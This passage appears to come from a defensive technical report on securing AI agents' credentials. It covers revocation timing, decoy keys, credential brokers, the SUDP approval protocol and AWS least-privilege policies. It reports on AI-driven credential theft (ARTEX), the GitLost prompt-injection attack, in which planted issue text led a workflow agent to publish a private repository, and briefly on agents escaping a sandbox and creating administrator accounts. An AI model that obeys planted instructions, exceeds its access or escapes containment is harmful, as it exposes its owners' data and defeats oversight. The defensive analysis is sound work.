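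The setting and the number of attempts can matter more than the choice of model. In February 2026 Anthropic reported on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. According to VentureBeat, an attack on it failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some cases evidently resisted every attempt.

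Newer models resist attacks much better, but repeated attempts still help the attacker. With Opus 5, going from one attempt to 15 raised the attack success rate tenfold. A project that lets anyone post issues gives an outsider plenty of attempts, so its maintainers should judge a model by the attack success rate after many attempts.

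## How fast leaked credentials are used and what revocation can undo

A leaked credential does harm only if somebody uses it before it expires or its owner revokes it. In 2026 the fastest attackers used leaked credentials within seconds or minutes, while many owners left leaked keys working for years.

### From a code search to a secret store in five minutes

Several of the fast cases involve ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). The operator sets a goal in plain language, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* reports that the developer published ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026 and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate.

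Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) reports that attackers used ARTEX to search GitHub for application secrets, the passwords programs use to identify themselves to other services. In the fastest case, an agent found a secret in public code, signed in as the application and, five minutes after starting its search, began taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's secret store. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, which GitGuardian sponsored, adds that a batch of requests failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, and that the agent succeeded with the right version about 28 seconds later, without human help.

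Somebody had left a working secret in public code, and the application had permission to read the secret store. Fixing either problem would have stopped this route.

The five-minute figure describes one observed case, not an average, according to Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026). Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributed the case to an AI agent without naming ARTEX, although Help Net Security treats it as part of the ARTEX campaign. Which framework was used matters little to defenders, since GitGuardian has catalogued roughly 45 such frameworks, counting variants.

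The five minutes are counted from the start of the search. By then the secret may have been public for years, in which case its owner had plenty of time to find it first.

### How the other cases compare

Attackers can try stolen keys within seconds. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, by the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026), describes decoy AWS credentials left on servers set up to attract attackers. Over six days, someone stole 53 of them and tried to use them to run a cheap AI model within ten seconds of each theft.

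In *Breached in 86 seconds* (2026), Sharma and Sedai, both of Microsoft, reconstructed an intrusion into a system that was running AI models. Identity credentials had left the system 86 seconds after a malicious software package arrived.

In a 13 November alert about ARTEX, the FBI warned that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* notes that the alert only summarises 11 earlier reports. The three-hour figure appeared in Microsoft's October account of Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, so the alert does not independently confirm Microsoft's finding.

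That group also attacked customers of ConnectWise, which sells backup services. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the compromise gave access to more than 2,250 customer environments, but The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* quotes Microsoft saying the group attempted to sign in to that many. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised environments, about 7% of that number, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*.

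Google's case shows that an attacker can also build the tools quickly. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes an intruder who had already entered one organisation's cloud account. The intruder used an AI coding chatbot and a group of agents to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of other organisations' credentials in less than six hours. The requests looked more legitimate because they came from the victim's own network addresses. Google separately found a server holding more than 23,800 stolen secrets, with a dashboard for sorting and checking them.

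These times measure different things:

| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
| :- | :- | :- | -: |
| Decoy AWS keys | Theft of the key | First attempt to use it | Within 10 seconds |
| Sharma and Sedai's case | Malicious package arrives | Identity credentials leave the system | 86 seconds |
| Microsoft, November | Search of public code | Data leaves the secret store | 5 minutes |
| Storm-0940, fastest cases | Initial targeting | Privileged access | Under 3 hours |
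| Google | Planning of the campaign | Thousands of credentials stolen | Under 6 hours |

The attacker in the Sysdig case gained administrator access in eight minutes, which fits the same pattern. But companies publicise cases like these partly because they are fast, and none of these figures measures how the average changes from year to year. Sharma and Sedai write that timelines of hours or days are still the norm. The evidence therefore shows that the fastest attacks now take minutes, but provides much less information about how long a typical attack takes.

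AI's role is also easy to overstate, since a simple script can test a stolen key within ten seconds. The agent in Microsoft's case did something harder when it worked out why its requests had failed and corrected them, which might have taken a person several minutes. CyberInsider reports that Google has not seen attackers run autonomous attacks from beginning to end.

### Stolen keys that paid for more theft

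Amazon's account of another ARTEX campaign, which Cybernews summarises, covers 3 October to 5 November. Agents looked for AI applications exposed to the internet, took the API keys stored in them, checked that the keys worked and added them to a shared pool. These keys then paid for the AI models that ran the agents, which helped fund the search for more keys.

The operators told the agents to grade every stolen credential by whether it worked and what it could access. A company that hasn't graded its own credentials this way may know less about a stolen one than the thief does.

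Amazon learned how the campaign worked because the agents included their working notes in requests to its decoy servers. Amazon warns that the attackers didn't necessarily breach every target named in the notes. It links the campaigns to China with moderate confidence, based partly on the language of the prompts and the time-zone settings.

The campaign suggests that a key can do harm even if it opens no company data. A key for an AI model may let a stranger spend the owner's money on attacking others. METR's stolen key, which bought about $600,000 of model use, was of this kind. A spending limit would restrict such a key better than any file permission.

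### Keys that stay valid for years

Help Net Security reports that when GitGuardian retested secrets in January 2026 that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked. If owners revoked such secrets at a steady rate, about half would still work after five or six years.

The sample probably makes owners look slower than they are, because it excludes keys that owners cancelled before GitGuardian first tested them. Some keys in the sample may also give access to nothing valuable. Even so, an agent searching old public code today can expect to find many keys that work.

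Deleting an exposed key from the code doesn't help much. GitGuardian gave an ARTEX agent a practice repository with nine planted credentials, one of which the developer had removed in the next change. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine, including the deleted one. According to Infobae, GitHub advises replacing an exposed credential immediately and treating its removal from the history as part of the clean-up.

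Large security teams also miss credentials that need replacing. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* reports that in mid-May 2026 an attacker used stolen Microsoft build secrets to publish malicious packages. Others removed the packages quickly, but Microsoft apparently never replaced the secrets. About a month later, the same attacker seems to have used them again to compromise 73 of Microsoft's code repositories.

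### How long a thief can use a credential

Let L be the time from the leak until the credential expires, R the time until its owner revokes it, and D the time until an attacker is ready to use it. The usable window W is then

W = min(L, R) − D,

or zero if the result is negative. Only revocation can close the window of a static key.

The table uses delays of five minutes, as in Microsoft's case, and ten seconds, as with the decoy keys. It assumes that attackers are already looking when the leak happens and that each token is new.

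| Credential | Revoked after | Window with a 5-minute delay | Window with a 10-second delay |
| :- | :- | -: | -: |
| Static key | 4 years | Almost 4 years | Almost 4 years |
| Static key | 1 day | 23 h 55 min | 23 h 59 min 50 s |
| Static key | 10 minutes | 5 min | 9 min 50 s |
| One-hour token | Not before it expires | 55 min | 59 min 50 s |
| Five-minute token | Not before it expires | None | 4 min 50 s |

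Replacing an unmonitored static key with a one-hour token cuts the window in which a leaked credential can be used from years to under an hour. But a 55-minute window is still eleven times as long as the agent in Microsoft's case needed to get from its search to the secret store. A five-minute token would stop that agent, but not an attacker who is ready to use the token within ten seconds.

Tokens usually leak partway through their lives, which slightly reduces the time an attacker has to use them. If a one-hour token is equally likely to leak at any point and an attacker takes five minutes to start using it, one in twelve leaked tokens will expire first. Across all leaks, the attacker can use the token for an average of 55² ÷ 120, or about 25 minutes.

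Revoking a token that expires after an hour reduces the time an attacker can use it only if the owner acts within that hour. Few companies can rely on doing that overnight, so short lifetimes are useful even with a good security team. The US standards agency NIST wants agents' credentials to be valid only for as long as they are needed and restricted to the intended recipient, according to Biometric Update.

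### What revocation leaves behind

The formula describes a credential that the thief uses directly, but thieves often exchange it for something else. An application secret, for example, lets its holder request access tokens, and many services accept a token until it expires without checking whether the secret still works. If a thief first uses a secret at minute 5 and requests a one-hour token just before the owner revokes the secret at minute 10, access can continue until minute 70. The window is then 65 minutes instead of five.

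An intrusion by a group Microsoft calls Storm-3168 shows several of these leftovers at once. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* says the attacker controlled two application identities. The attacker used one to make more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts in about seven minutes, and most of the targeted accounts disappeared. Microsoft counted five tokens issued to that identity. The attacker used four for the deletions and the fifth to list storage and collect its access keys.

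Revoking the identity's secret would not have restored the storage or cancelled the storage keys, which are separate credentials. Locks on certain resources and protection against deletion did block part of the attack, even though the attacker had a valid identity with broad permissions. These controls are therefore a useful backup when revocation comes too late.

An intruder may also create new ways in. Microsoft (2026) describes a different group, Storm-2949, which tried to add its own credentials to an application so that its access would outlast the stolen user accounts. The attempt failed because the identity lacked the necessary permission. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖* reports that attackers in one ARTEX case did add credentials to an application and gave it the Global Administrator role. The 22 administrator accounts that OpenAI's agents created during the July incidents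 were the same kind of problem.

Copied data can't be recovered at all. The company can only work out what left and warn the people it concerns.

### The order of the response

Suppose the build token from the invented company leaks. It opens the source code and the build system, where the production key and the test payment key are stored. A sensible response has four steps:

1. **Revoke the token and stop its sessions.** In AWS, an explicit deny on the identity also blocks temporary credentials that it has already received, because AWS checks the policies again at each request.
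2. **Find what it touched.** Engineers search the logs for everything the identity did since the leak, including requests for other credentials.
3. **Remove what it created.** This means new accounts, keys, role assignments and changes to code or policies.
4. **Rotate what it could read.** Here that is the production key and the test payment key. If the logs show that someone used the production key, the whole procedure starts again from that key.

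The company removes the intruder's access before rotating keys because a new production key is no safer than the old one while the intruder still has an extra administrator account. In an emergency, the company may want to replace the production key immediately, but it should then expect to replace it again.

The fourth step covers what the token gave access to, which may be far more than the logs show was read. Good logs can justify a shorter list, but copying a key from an ordinary file may leave no trace.

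According to Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX*, the FBI advises companies to preserve sign-in logs and other evidence before revoking credentials, but not to delay urgent containment. Because attackers move within minutes, containment will often be too urgent to wait. Disabling an identity without deleting it is a reasonable compromise, since it ends the access and keeps the identity's settings available to investigators.

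### When rotation breaks things

When an owner revokes a key, any program that still uses it stops working. Jetstream Security's *AI Advisory* describes a company that found malware on an employee's computer that held AI keys, some shared across the team. The company replaced every AI key that its developers and agents used. Replacing the keys significantly reduced productivity and affected production systems.

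Sharing the key made the damage worse, because replacing a shared key affects everyone who uses it. Help Net Security recommends finding out which applications depend on a credential before rotating it. That is good advice to follow before any leak, when a company has time to identify them.

If a service accepts two keys at once, engineers can issue a new key, move every program to it and then revoke the old one. This avoids an outage, but the leaked key keeps working until the switch is finished. Suppose that revoking the key immediately would cause a $20,000 outage, that switching keys first would take four hours and cause no outage, and that misuse would cost $500,000. Waiting to revoke is cheaper only if the chance of misuse during those four hours is below 4%.

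A production key in public code probably fails that test now that agents search for such keys, while a key that appeared only in a model provider's private logs would usually pass. A fixed rule of rotating every key immediately, or always waiting for the weekly maintenance slot, would get one of these two cases wrong.

### Decoy credentials as an alarm

All of this depends on someone noticing the theft. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that ARTEX is noisy by default, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says such frameworks "trade stealth for speed". But a thief with a valid key signs in successfully, so alarms set to detect failed passwords will miss it.

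A decoy credential fills part of this gap. It looks like a real key but gives no access, and no legitimate program uses it, so any attempt to use it is suspicious. The company places it where a thief would look, such as a configuration file or a build machine. Microsoft recommends decoys against ARTEX, and @IT reports that they gave high-precision detection and reduced attack traffic.

The thief may still try some real keys before setting off the alarm. If a machine holds n real keys and k decoys, and the thief tries them in random order, the thief will try n ÷ (k + 1) real keys on average before the first decoy. With nine real keys, that average is 4.5 for one decoy and 2.25 for three. If the thief tests all the keys within ten seconds, a person has no time to react, so the alarm should automatically revoke the real keys stored beside the decoy, at least those whose revocation wouldn't stop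 an important service.

A decoy key can't detect a thief who takes only one real key, or a key that leaked from somewhere else, but it can catch the company's own agents. An agent that gets an authentication error and looks for another token may well try the decoy, which alerts the company to the behavior without giving the agent any access.

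## Letting an agent use a service without seeing the secret

A credential broker is a separate service that makes the authenticated request for the agent and returns only the result. The agent can't leak the key because it never receives it.

In the invented company, the build token sat in the deployment settings, where the agent could read it. Suppose the company moves the token into a secret store that only the broker can open, and the agent investigating the empty sales report asks for the log of last night's build:

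1. The agent names a service and an action, in this case the build system and reading one log. It sends no key.
2. The broker checks the agent's identity, using something the platform can verify about the running program. A password would only be another secret for the agent to hold.
3. The broker checks that its policy allows this agent to read build logs and that the address belongs to the build system.
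4. The broker fetches the build token from the secret store and attaches it to the request, outside the agent's environment.
5. The broker sends the request and receives the reply.
6. It removes the token from the reply, in case the build system repeated it, and passes the rest to the agent.
7. It logs which agent asked for what, and the outcome.

Permit, which sells access-control software, describes much the same sequence for its own gateway in *Outbound Credentials*. The destination check is essential because planted text could otherwise get the agent to make a request that sends the build token to an attacker's server.

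An agent that has followed planted instructions can still give a convincing reason for its request. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026), a draft design, therefore records the agent's stated reason for use in later investigations but forbids the broker to consider it when deciding on the request.

When the broker cleans a reply, it can find and remove the token it attached because it has the exact value, but it can't detect other secrets as easily. The company's build system also stores the production key, so a broker that let the agent read any file there could return that key in an ordinary reply. The reply to a request to create a new cloud key also contains that new key. The policy has to exclude requests like these.

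### Proxies, vaults and bound tokens

Some brokers are network proxies, which sit between the agent and the internet and add credentials to outgoing requests. Infisical (2026) released an open-source one called Agent Vault in April. A company can route an agent's traffic through it without changing the agent's code. The agent's environment contains no key to find, which is a better argument for the proxy than the one Infisical makes. Infisical argues that the agent doesn't know the proxy exists and so can't try to get around it, which is doubtful because an agent with a command line can usually inspect its own network settings.

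Other brokers are vaults. The agent chooses from a list of connectors, each a stored entry for one outside service, and the vault calls that service.

In the third design, the broker gives the agent a short-lived bound token, which is useless without its private key. The agent's program holds that key and calls the service directly.

| Design | What the agent holds | What a thief could take from it | Main drawback |
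| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Network proxy | No real credential | Nothing that works elsewhere | Every call depends on the proxy |
| Vault that performs the call | The name of a connector | Nothing that works elsewhere | Somebody has to configure each service correctly |
| Bound short-lived token | A token and its private key | Both together, until the token expires | The service has to check the private key |

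Hartman prefers short-lived tokens and would use a proxy mainly for services that can't check the private key. A proxy adds a network hop to every call, and if it fails, every agent behind it stops. agentgateway (2026), a project that makes such a proxy, argues for using one because even a short-lived token is a reusable secret inside a system that nobody trusts with one. Binding the token to a private key partly answers that objection, but Hartman concedes that a thief who takes both the token and the key defeats the binding. For an agent that reads text from strangers, the proxy's extra delay is probably worth it.

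Product names don't reliably indicate which design a company is buying. 1Password announced a "Credential Broker" in June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *1Password Credential Broker reduces secret sprawl through identity-based credential delivery* (2026), the product's first version verifies a GitHub workflow and then delivers the approved credential to it. This is better than storing a permanent key in the workflow, but an agent running there might still be able to read the credential.

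### The token vault in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AgentCore is a set of AWS services for building and running agents. AWS's *Securing AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity* follows an agent that schedules meetings in a user's Google calendar:

1. The user signs in to a web application, which passes the user's token to the agent.
2. The agent exchanges it for a token of its own, tied to that user.
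3. The first time, the user also signs in to Google and agrees to give access to the calendar.
4. AgentCore stores the resulting Google token in its token vault, under both the agent's identity and the user's.
5. When the agent later presents its own token, the vault returns the Google token.
6. The agent calls Google Calendar with it.

According to AWS, only the combination of agent and user that obtained a credential can retrieve it from the vault. An agent that obtained a Google token for one user therefore can't fetch it when working for another.

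In steps 5 and 6, however, the agent's code receives a working Google token. This part of AgentCore is therefore a well-guarded store of access tokens rather than a full broker. A thief who copied the token could use it until it expired, though only for calendar events. The developer's surrounding code determines whether the language model also sees the token.

AWS promises in *Manage credential providers with AgentCore Identity* that agents never have direct access to long-term secrets or to refresh tokens, which programs use to obtain new access tokens. That promise does not seem to cover stored API keys, many of which never expire. A sample AWS policy appears to let a chosen agent identity fetch one.

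AgentCore also includes a gateway that is much closer to a full broker. According to AWS's *Set up outbound authorization for your gateway*, the gateway itself authenticates to the outside service. Guidance on the developer site Tessl makes AgentCore's gateway the default and direct calls from the agent's code a fallback.

### Sixteen probes of one vault

Kenney and colleagues tested whether a vault that makes the call itself keeps its keys out of the agent's environment. The vault was their employer's product, and they ran the tests in their own account on 27 September 2026.

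They ran two experiments, one with a connector for GitHub and one with a connector for FRED, a source of economic data. In each, code in the agent's sandbox made a fixed series of probes, with the expected result of each decided beforehand. One kind of probe checked that an authorised request worked. The others looked for keys where none should be:

- in 20 environment variables and 12 common locations for credential files
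- in the replies of three websites that send back whatever request they receive
- at the instance metadata services of two cloud providers
- in requests to services unrelated to the connector

All 16 scored probes had the expected result. The GitHub request succeeded even though the code that made it never held a key, and none of the three websites returned a key.

The FRED request failed because the vault put the key in a header, whereas FRED expects it in the web address. Kenney and colleagues reasonably counted this separately, as a functional failure that exposed nothing. But one of the two connectors didn't work, and a developer facing that error might be tempted to paste the key into the code.

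Kenney and colleagues acknowledge that sixteen chosen probes can't provide a leak rate. They didn't test what happens when a service redirects a request to another address or when an attacker controls an approved service, and they didn't verify how the vault separates different customers' keys. The probes were fixed, so nobody tried to trick an agent. The experiments are good evidence that the basic mechanism works when configured correctly, but weak evidence about how it would withstand a determined attack.

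Kenney and colleagues also rated eight threats before and after adding the vault. Each score multiplies likelihood by impact, both on a scale of 1 to 5, and reflects their own judgement. These are four of the eight:

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Somebody pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| The agent finds a credential where it runs | 20 | 4 |
| Prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
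| A connector has too many permissions | 20 | 15 |

The vault hardly changes the last score because a key with permission to delete files can still delete them when the vault uses it for the agent.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy named the confused deputy problem in 1988, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre now warns of it in agents. His example was a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in a protected folder, where it recorded usage statistics. A user told it to save debugging output to a file in that folder. The file held the company's billing records, and the compiler overwrote them. The user had no permission to write there and hadn't stolen anyone else's.

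An agent behind a broker can be tricked into misusing its authority, like the compiler in "The Confused Deputy". Suppose the broker allows the agent to read build logs and post comments, and planted text leads it to post a confidential log in a public place. The requests would pass the broker's checks because the agent is genuine, both actions are permitted and the addresses are correct. The broker would then attach the right credentials and send the requests.

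The receiving service may not detect a problem either, because it often receives only the broker's identity. AgentCore's gateway can connect to six kinds of target. Judging by the methods AWS lists, three of them, including Lambda functions, offer no way to authenticate as the user who made the request. A Lambda function accepts only the gateway's role. If two users have different rights, the company has to check those rights before the request leaves the gateway, or pass the user's details another way.

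### GitLost

In July 2026 Noma Security's research arm disclosed a confused-deputy attack, which it named GitLost, on GitHub Agentic Workflows. This product lets a project's owners write instructions in ordinary text for an agent that runs on GitHub's build system. The researchers posted an issue in a public project. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that the agent handling the issue read a private repository belonging to the same organisation and published its contents. The researchers did not need a stolen credential.

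GitHub had taken considerable care to prevent credential theft. Its *Under the hood* (2026), published four months earlier, describes an agent with no access to secrets. Separate containers hold the token for GitHub and the key for the AI model, and a firewall restricts the agent's internet access. The agent must queue its changes to GitHub rather than make them directly. After it stops, automatic checks limit the type and number of changes, moderate their content and remove secrets.

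Those checks don't seem to have helped against GitLost. An agent that answers issues normally posts comments, and the text of a private repository may contain no key for a filter to find.

GitHub had warned that an agent without secrets could still do harm, but its examples were spam and objectionable links. It also said it planned controls based on whether a repository is public or private and on who wrote the text the agent reads. A rule against publishing anything from a private repository in a public one would probably have stopped this attack.

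News reports disagree about who was at fault. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) calls it a critical vulnerability in the product, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames the workflow's setup. According to The Next Web, Noma says no code change can fix the flaw. Each is partly right. Narrower permissions would have prevented the leak, and an agent that answers public issues seldom needs to read private repositories. But no software update can make a language model reliably ignore planted instructions.

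The attack also required someone to assign an issue, because that started the workflow, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026). Outsiders can't normally assign issues on GitHub, so a maintainer or an automatic rule would have had to do it for them.

The weakness was already known in May 2025, when Willison described a similar attack in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner had used a public issue to get an agent to reveal private information through GitHub's official MCP server. In both cases the agent used access that somebody had deliberately given it.

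### Tying each use of a secret to an approval

A broker would be harder to confuse if each request needed its own permission, which is the idea behind the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's use of secrets as a confused-deputy problem with the added condition that the agent must never gain authority it could reuse.

The protocol involves the agent, an authoriser, who is usually a person with a passkey on a phone or laptop, and a custodian, which plays the part of the broker:

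1. The agent makes its usual request, with a harmless reference in place of the secret.
2. The custodian rewrites the request in a standard form, o, which states the action, the target, an expiry time and how many times the action may run. It also generates a one-time value, r.
3. The authoriser's device displays o. If the person approves, the passkey signs β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o)). Here H turns its input into a short fingerprint, ‖ means joining values end to end, and the label is a fixed text that marks the purpose of the signature.
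4. The custodian calculates β again from the operation it has been asked to run, and checks the signature against it.
5. The custodian unlocks the secret with a key that came with the approval, makes the call and returns the result to the agent.

If planted text changes the operation after the person has approved it, H(o) changes, so β no longer matches the signature and the custodian refuses the operation. Nobody can replay an old approval to obtain another one, because r works only once.

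Yu and colleagues define seven security properties and prove that the protocol has six of them under standard cryptographic assumptions. The seventh, protecting the secret from somebody who can read the custodian's memory while it works, requires special hardware. They also rated ten other approaches. The credential proxies mostly kept the secret away from the agent but didn't tie its use to an operation that a person had approved. The delegation schemes recorded approvals but left a reusable token with the agent. Yu and colleagues' own design came out best, which isn't surprising because they chose the criteria, but the gap they identify is real. Sweeney proposed a similar design in a July 2026 draft, which ties permissions to particular operations and keeps the underlying OAuth tokens from the agent.

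In a speed test, a call through the protocol took 1.21 milliseconds on average, 0.76 milliseconds more than a direct call with a token. That difference is negligible, but Yu and colleagues simulated the passkey in software, so the figure excludes the time a person takes to read and approve a request. If that takes five seconds, it adds more than 6,000 times as much delay as the protocol does.

The authoriser can sign a standing approval that covers repeated use until it expires, so that each use doesn't need a new approval. A workflow that answers issues overnight would almost certainly need one. If that approval covered reading the organisation's repositories and posting comments, it would have covered GitLost too. A person approving each comment might have noticed the private text, but Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the custodian will carry out a dangerous request if somebody approves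 it.

### The broker as a target

A broker holds the keys that would otherwise be spread across many agents, so an attacker gains much more by breaking into it than into any one agent. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten agents each hold one key and each has a 5% chance of leaking it in a year. The company can expect to lose half a key a year. If a broker holds all ten keys and has a 1% chance of being breached in a year, the expected loss falls to a tenth of a key, but a breach exposes all ten at once. The broker is the better choice on average, provided the company can survive such a breach.

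Hartman rates the compromise of the component that delivers credentials as critical, the highest rating in the draft. The draft's main example is LiteLLM, a gateway that stores many companies' keys for different AI providers and sends their requests to those providers. In March 2026 attackers added a credential stealer to its software packages. Hartman cites estimates that the wider campaign stole more than 300 GB of compressed credentials and affected about 500,000 corporate identities.

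Hartman uses the case to argue for a broker, but it also shows the risk of using one, since LiteLLM was itself a central service holding many keys. To limit that risk, the draft splits the work between a component that decides whether to allow a request, without ever handling credentials, and a second that delivers credentials but makes no decisions. An attacker who takes over the first can approve requests but can't read the keys. The second must still hold a key briefly in memory, and Hartman accepts that this risk can't be removed.

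Under the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, someone who copies the custodian's disk can't open the stored secrets, because the key that unlocks them comes from the authoriser's passkey. A standing approval probably weakens this protection, since the custodian needs that key each time it acts.

An agent must also have access to its broker, which makes the broker one of the few things a misbehaving agent can attack. The agents in OpenAI's July incident, for example, escaped their sandbox through flaws in Artifactory, which they were allowed to reach. GitHub's design similarly depends on three privileged containers: the firewall, the proxy for the AI model and the gateway to the agent's tools. A flaw in one of them could undo much of the isolation.

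An agent may also bypass the broker, for example by finding a colleague's token in a file and using it to contact the package server directly. Hartman therefore recommends blocking direct connections to any service the broker covers, and checking that service's own logs for requests that didn't come through the broker. Blocking them is difficult on a developer's laptop, because the developer needs those connections too.

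### Tools that need the secret itself

Some programs can't work with a broker that only adds a key to a web request. The AWS command-line program, for example, signs each request, so a proxy must support AWS's signing method and sign the request again with the real key. AgentCore's gateway does this for some targets.

Other programs need the secret on the machine where they run. A tool that decrypts a backup on the agent's machine needs the decryption key, and the company's own application may not start without a database password. If a coding agent has to run that application to test a change, the password normally ends up somewhere in the agent's environment.

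GitHub acknowledges that keeping every secret from a coding agent makes the agent less useful, because it needs wide access to compilers, scripts and project files. As a compromise, GitHub lets the agent read most of the build machine's files but covers selected folders with empty ones. This protects secrets only if somebody knows which folders contain them.

If a service accepts only permanent keys and a proxy isn't practical, Hartman's draft allows the broker to hand over the real key and schedule its revocation. It discourages this except for old systems, because the key stays valid indefinitely if revocation fails. For the application that needs a database password, it is better to use a separate test database with invented records and its own password. The agent can then read that password, and a leak would expose very little.

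## Limiting what an agent's own identity can do

Even if a broker holds every key, the agent still acts under its own identity, and anyone who hijacks the agent can do anything that identity is allowed to do. The company therefore has to give that identity only the permissions the task requires.

Suppose the invented company wants an agent to deploy new versions of the service that produces the sales reports, and to replace the password that the service uses for its database. The service runs as a Lambda function called `sales-report`, and AWS Secrets Manager stores the password under the name `sales-db`.

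### One identity, several roles

The company starts by giving the agent an identity that no person or other agent uses. Microsoft recommends recording a named owner and a purpose for each identity, so that somebody is responsible for its permissions and can shut it down. The agent normally keeps the same identity for as long as it exists, and the time limits apply to its permissions.

The agent spends much of its time diagnosing problems, and for that it needs a role that can read logs and settings but can't change anything. A separate role covers deployments and password changes. Microsoft warns that teams commonly lose this separation when they ask a read-only agent to fix the problems it finds.

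Even a read-only role may be too broad. AWS classifies fetching a secret's value as a "Read" action, the same level as looking up the secret's description, and fetching several secrets at once as "List". A role that allows every read and list action would therefore give an agent access to the company's passwords.

### Credentials for a single task

When a job starts, the software that launches the agent requests temporary AWS credentials for the right role. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends that these credentials last 15 to 60 minutes. The request can include a session policy, which can narrow the role's permissions for that session but cannot widen them. For a deployment, the session policy might allow only an update to `sales-report`, so those credentials can't access the password even though the role covers both jobs.

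AWS suggests a separate session policy for every tool the agent uses. A company can do this when it writes the agent's code. With a ready-made coding agent, the company has to create a role with narrow permissions beforehand and get developers to choose it.

It is safer for a separate launcher to request the narrow credentials and pass only those to the agent. In AWS's sample code, the agent's own program starts with one role and uses it to obtain a restricted session. If the model can run commands on the same machine, it may be able to use the original role to request a session without the restriction.

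Some tasks need more permissions than the agent's usual role allows. For example, if a new version of the service needs more memory, the agent has to change the function's settings, which takes a different permission from changing its code. The company could grant that permission for this one function and let it expire after 15 minutes. AWS describes automatic workflows that grant and withdraw such access. Automatic expiry is essential because temporary access without it becomes permanent in practice, according to Microsoft.

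### How the layers combine

In a typical role session, AWS allows a request only if every layer of policy allows it and no policy explicitly denies it:

allowed = (R ∩ S ∩ B ∩ O) − D

- R is what the role's own policy allows.
- S is what the session policy allows.
- B is what the permission boundary (the cap described earlier) allows.
- O is what the organisation-wide policy allows. AWS calls this a service control policy, and it caps whole accounts.
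- D is everything that any of these policies, or the resource's own policy, explicitly denies.

AWS skips the session policy, the boundary or the organisation-wide policy if the company hasn't set one. In the example, the session is for a deployment, and the boundary allows work on any function or secret but no changes to identities:

| Request | Role policy | Session policy | Boundary | Organisation | Result |
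| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Update `sales-report` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Replace the `sales-db` password | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Denied |
| Update the payroll service | No | No | Yes | Yes | Denied |
| Create a new role | No | No | No | Yes | Denied |

If somebody attaches an administrator policy to the role by mistake, the session policy still blocks everything except the deployment. If the launcher also omits the session policy, the agent can update the payroll service, but the permissions boundary still stops it from creating a role.

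AWS advises putting broad limits on the role and its permissions boundary, and limits for a single operation on the session. Policies can also restrict requests by region, time or network. If a policy accepts requests only from the company's private network, a stolen credential is much less useful on a thief's computer.

### Where the formula fails

AWS (2025) documents several exceptions, the most important of which is for resources that can have their own policies, such as secrets. If a secret's policy gives a role in the same account access, the role's own policy doesn't have to allow it, but the permissions boundary and session policy still do. If the secret's policy names a specific session of that role, the boundary and session policy don't have to allow it either. In both cases the organisation-wide policy still applies, and an explicit deny in any layer blocks the request.

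Leaving an action out of a permissions boundary is weaker than explicitly denying it. In an AWS example, the boundary for a user called Nikhil allows a few services, explicitly denies access to a storage folder of logs, and neither allows nor denies reading secrets. If the folder's own policy later lets Nikhil write to it, AWS still refuses him. But if a secret's own policy lets him read that secret, he can read it.

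An encryption key's own policy has to allow access, so a permissive role policy is not enough to use the key.

The organisation-wide policy has gaps too. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, it doesn't restrict the management account, which runs the organisation, or the special roles that AWS services use to work with one another. It also doesn't restrict users from outside the organisation who get access through a resource's own policy. A company should therefore keep agents out of its management account. In the other accounts, the policy restricts even the root user.

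### A policy for one service and one password

A first version of the role's policy could look like this:

```json
"Statement": [
  {"Effect": "Allow", "Action": "lambda:UpdateFunctionCode",
   "Resource": "arn:aws:lambda:eu-west-1:111122223333:function:sales-report"},
  {"Effect": "Allow", "Action": "secretsmanager:PutSecretValue",
   "Resource": "arn:aws:secretsmanager:eu-west-1:111122223333:secret:sales-db-a1b2c3"},
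  {"Effect": "Deny", "Resource": "*",
   "Action": ["iam:*", "sts:AssumeRole",
              "secretsmanager:*GetSecretValue", "secretsmanager:PutResourcePolicy"]}
]
```

The first statement lets the agent replace the code of one function but not change the role the function runs under, because AWS requires other permissions for that, including `iam:PassRole`.

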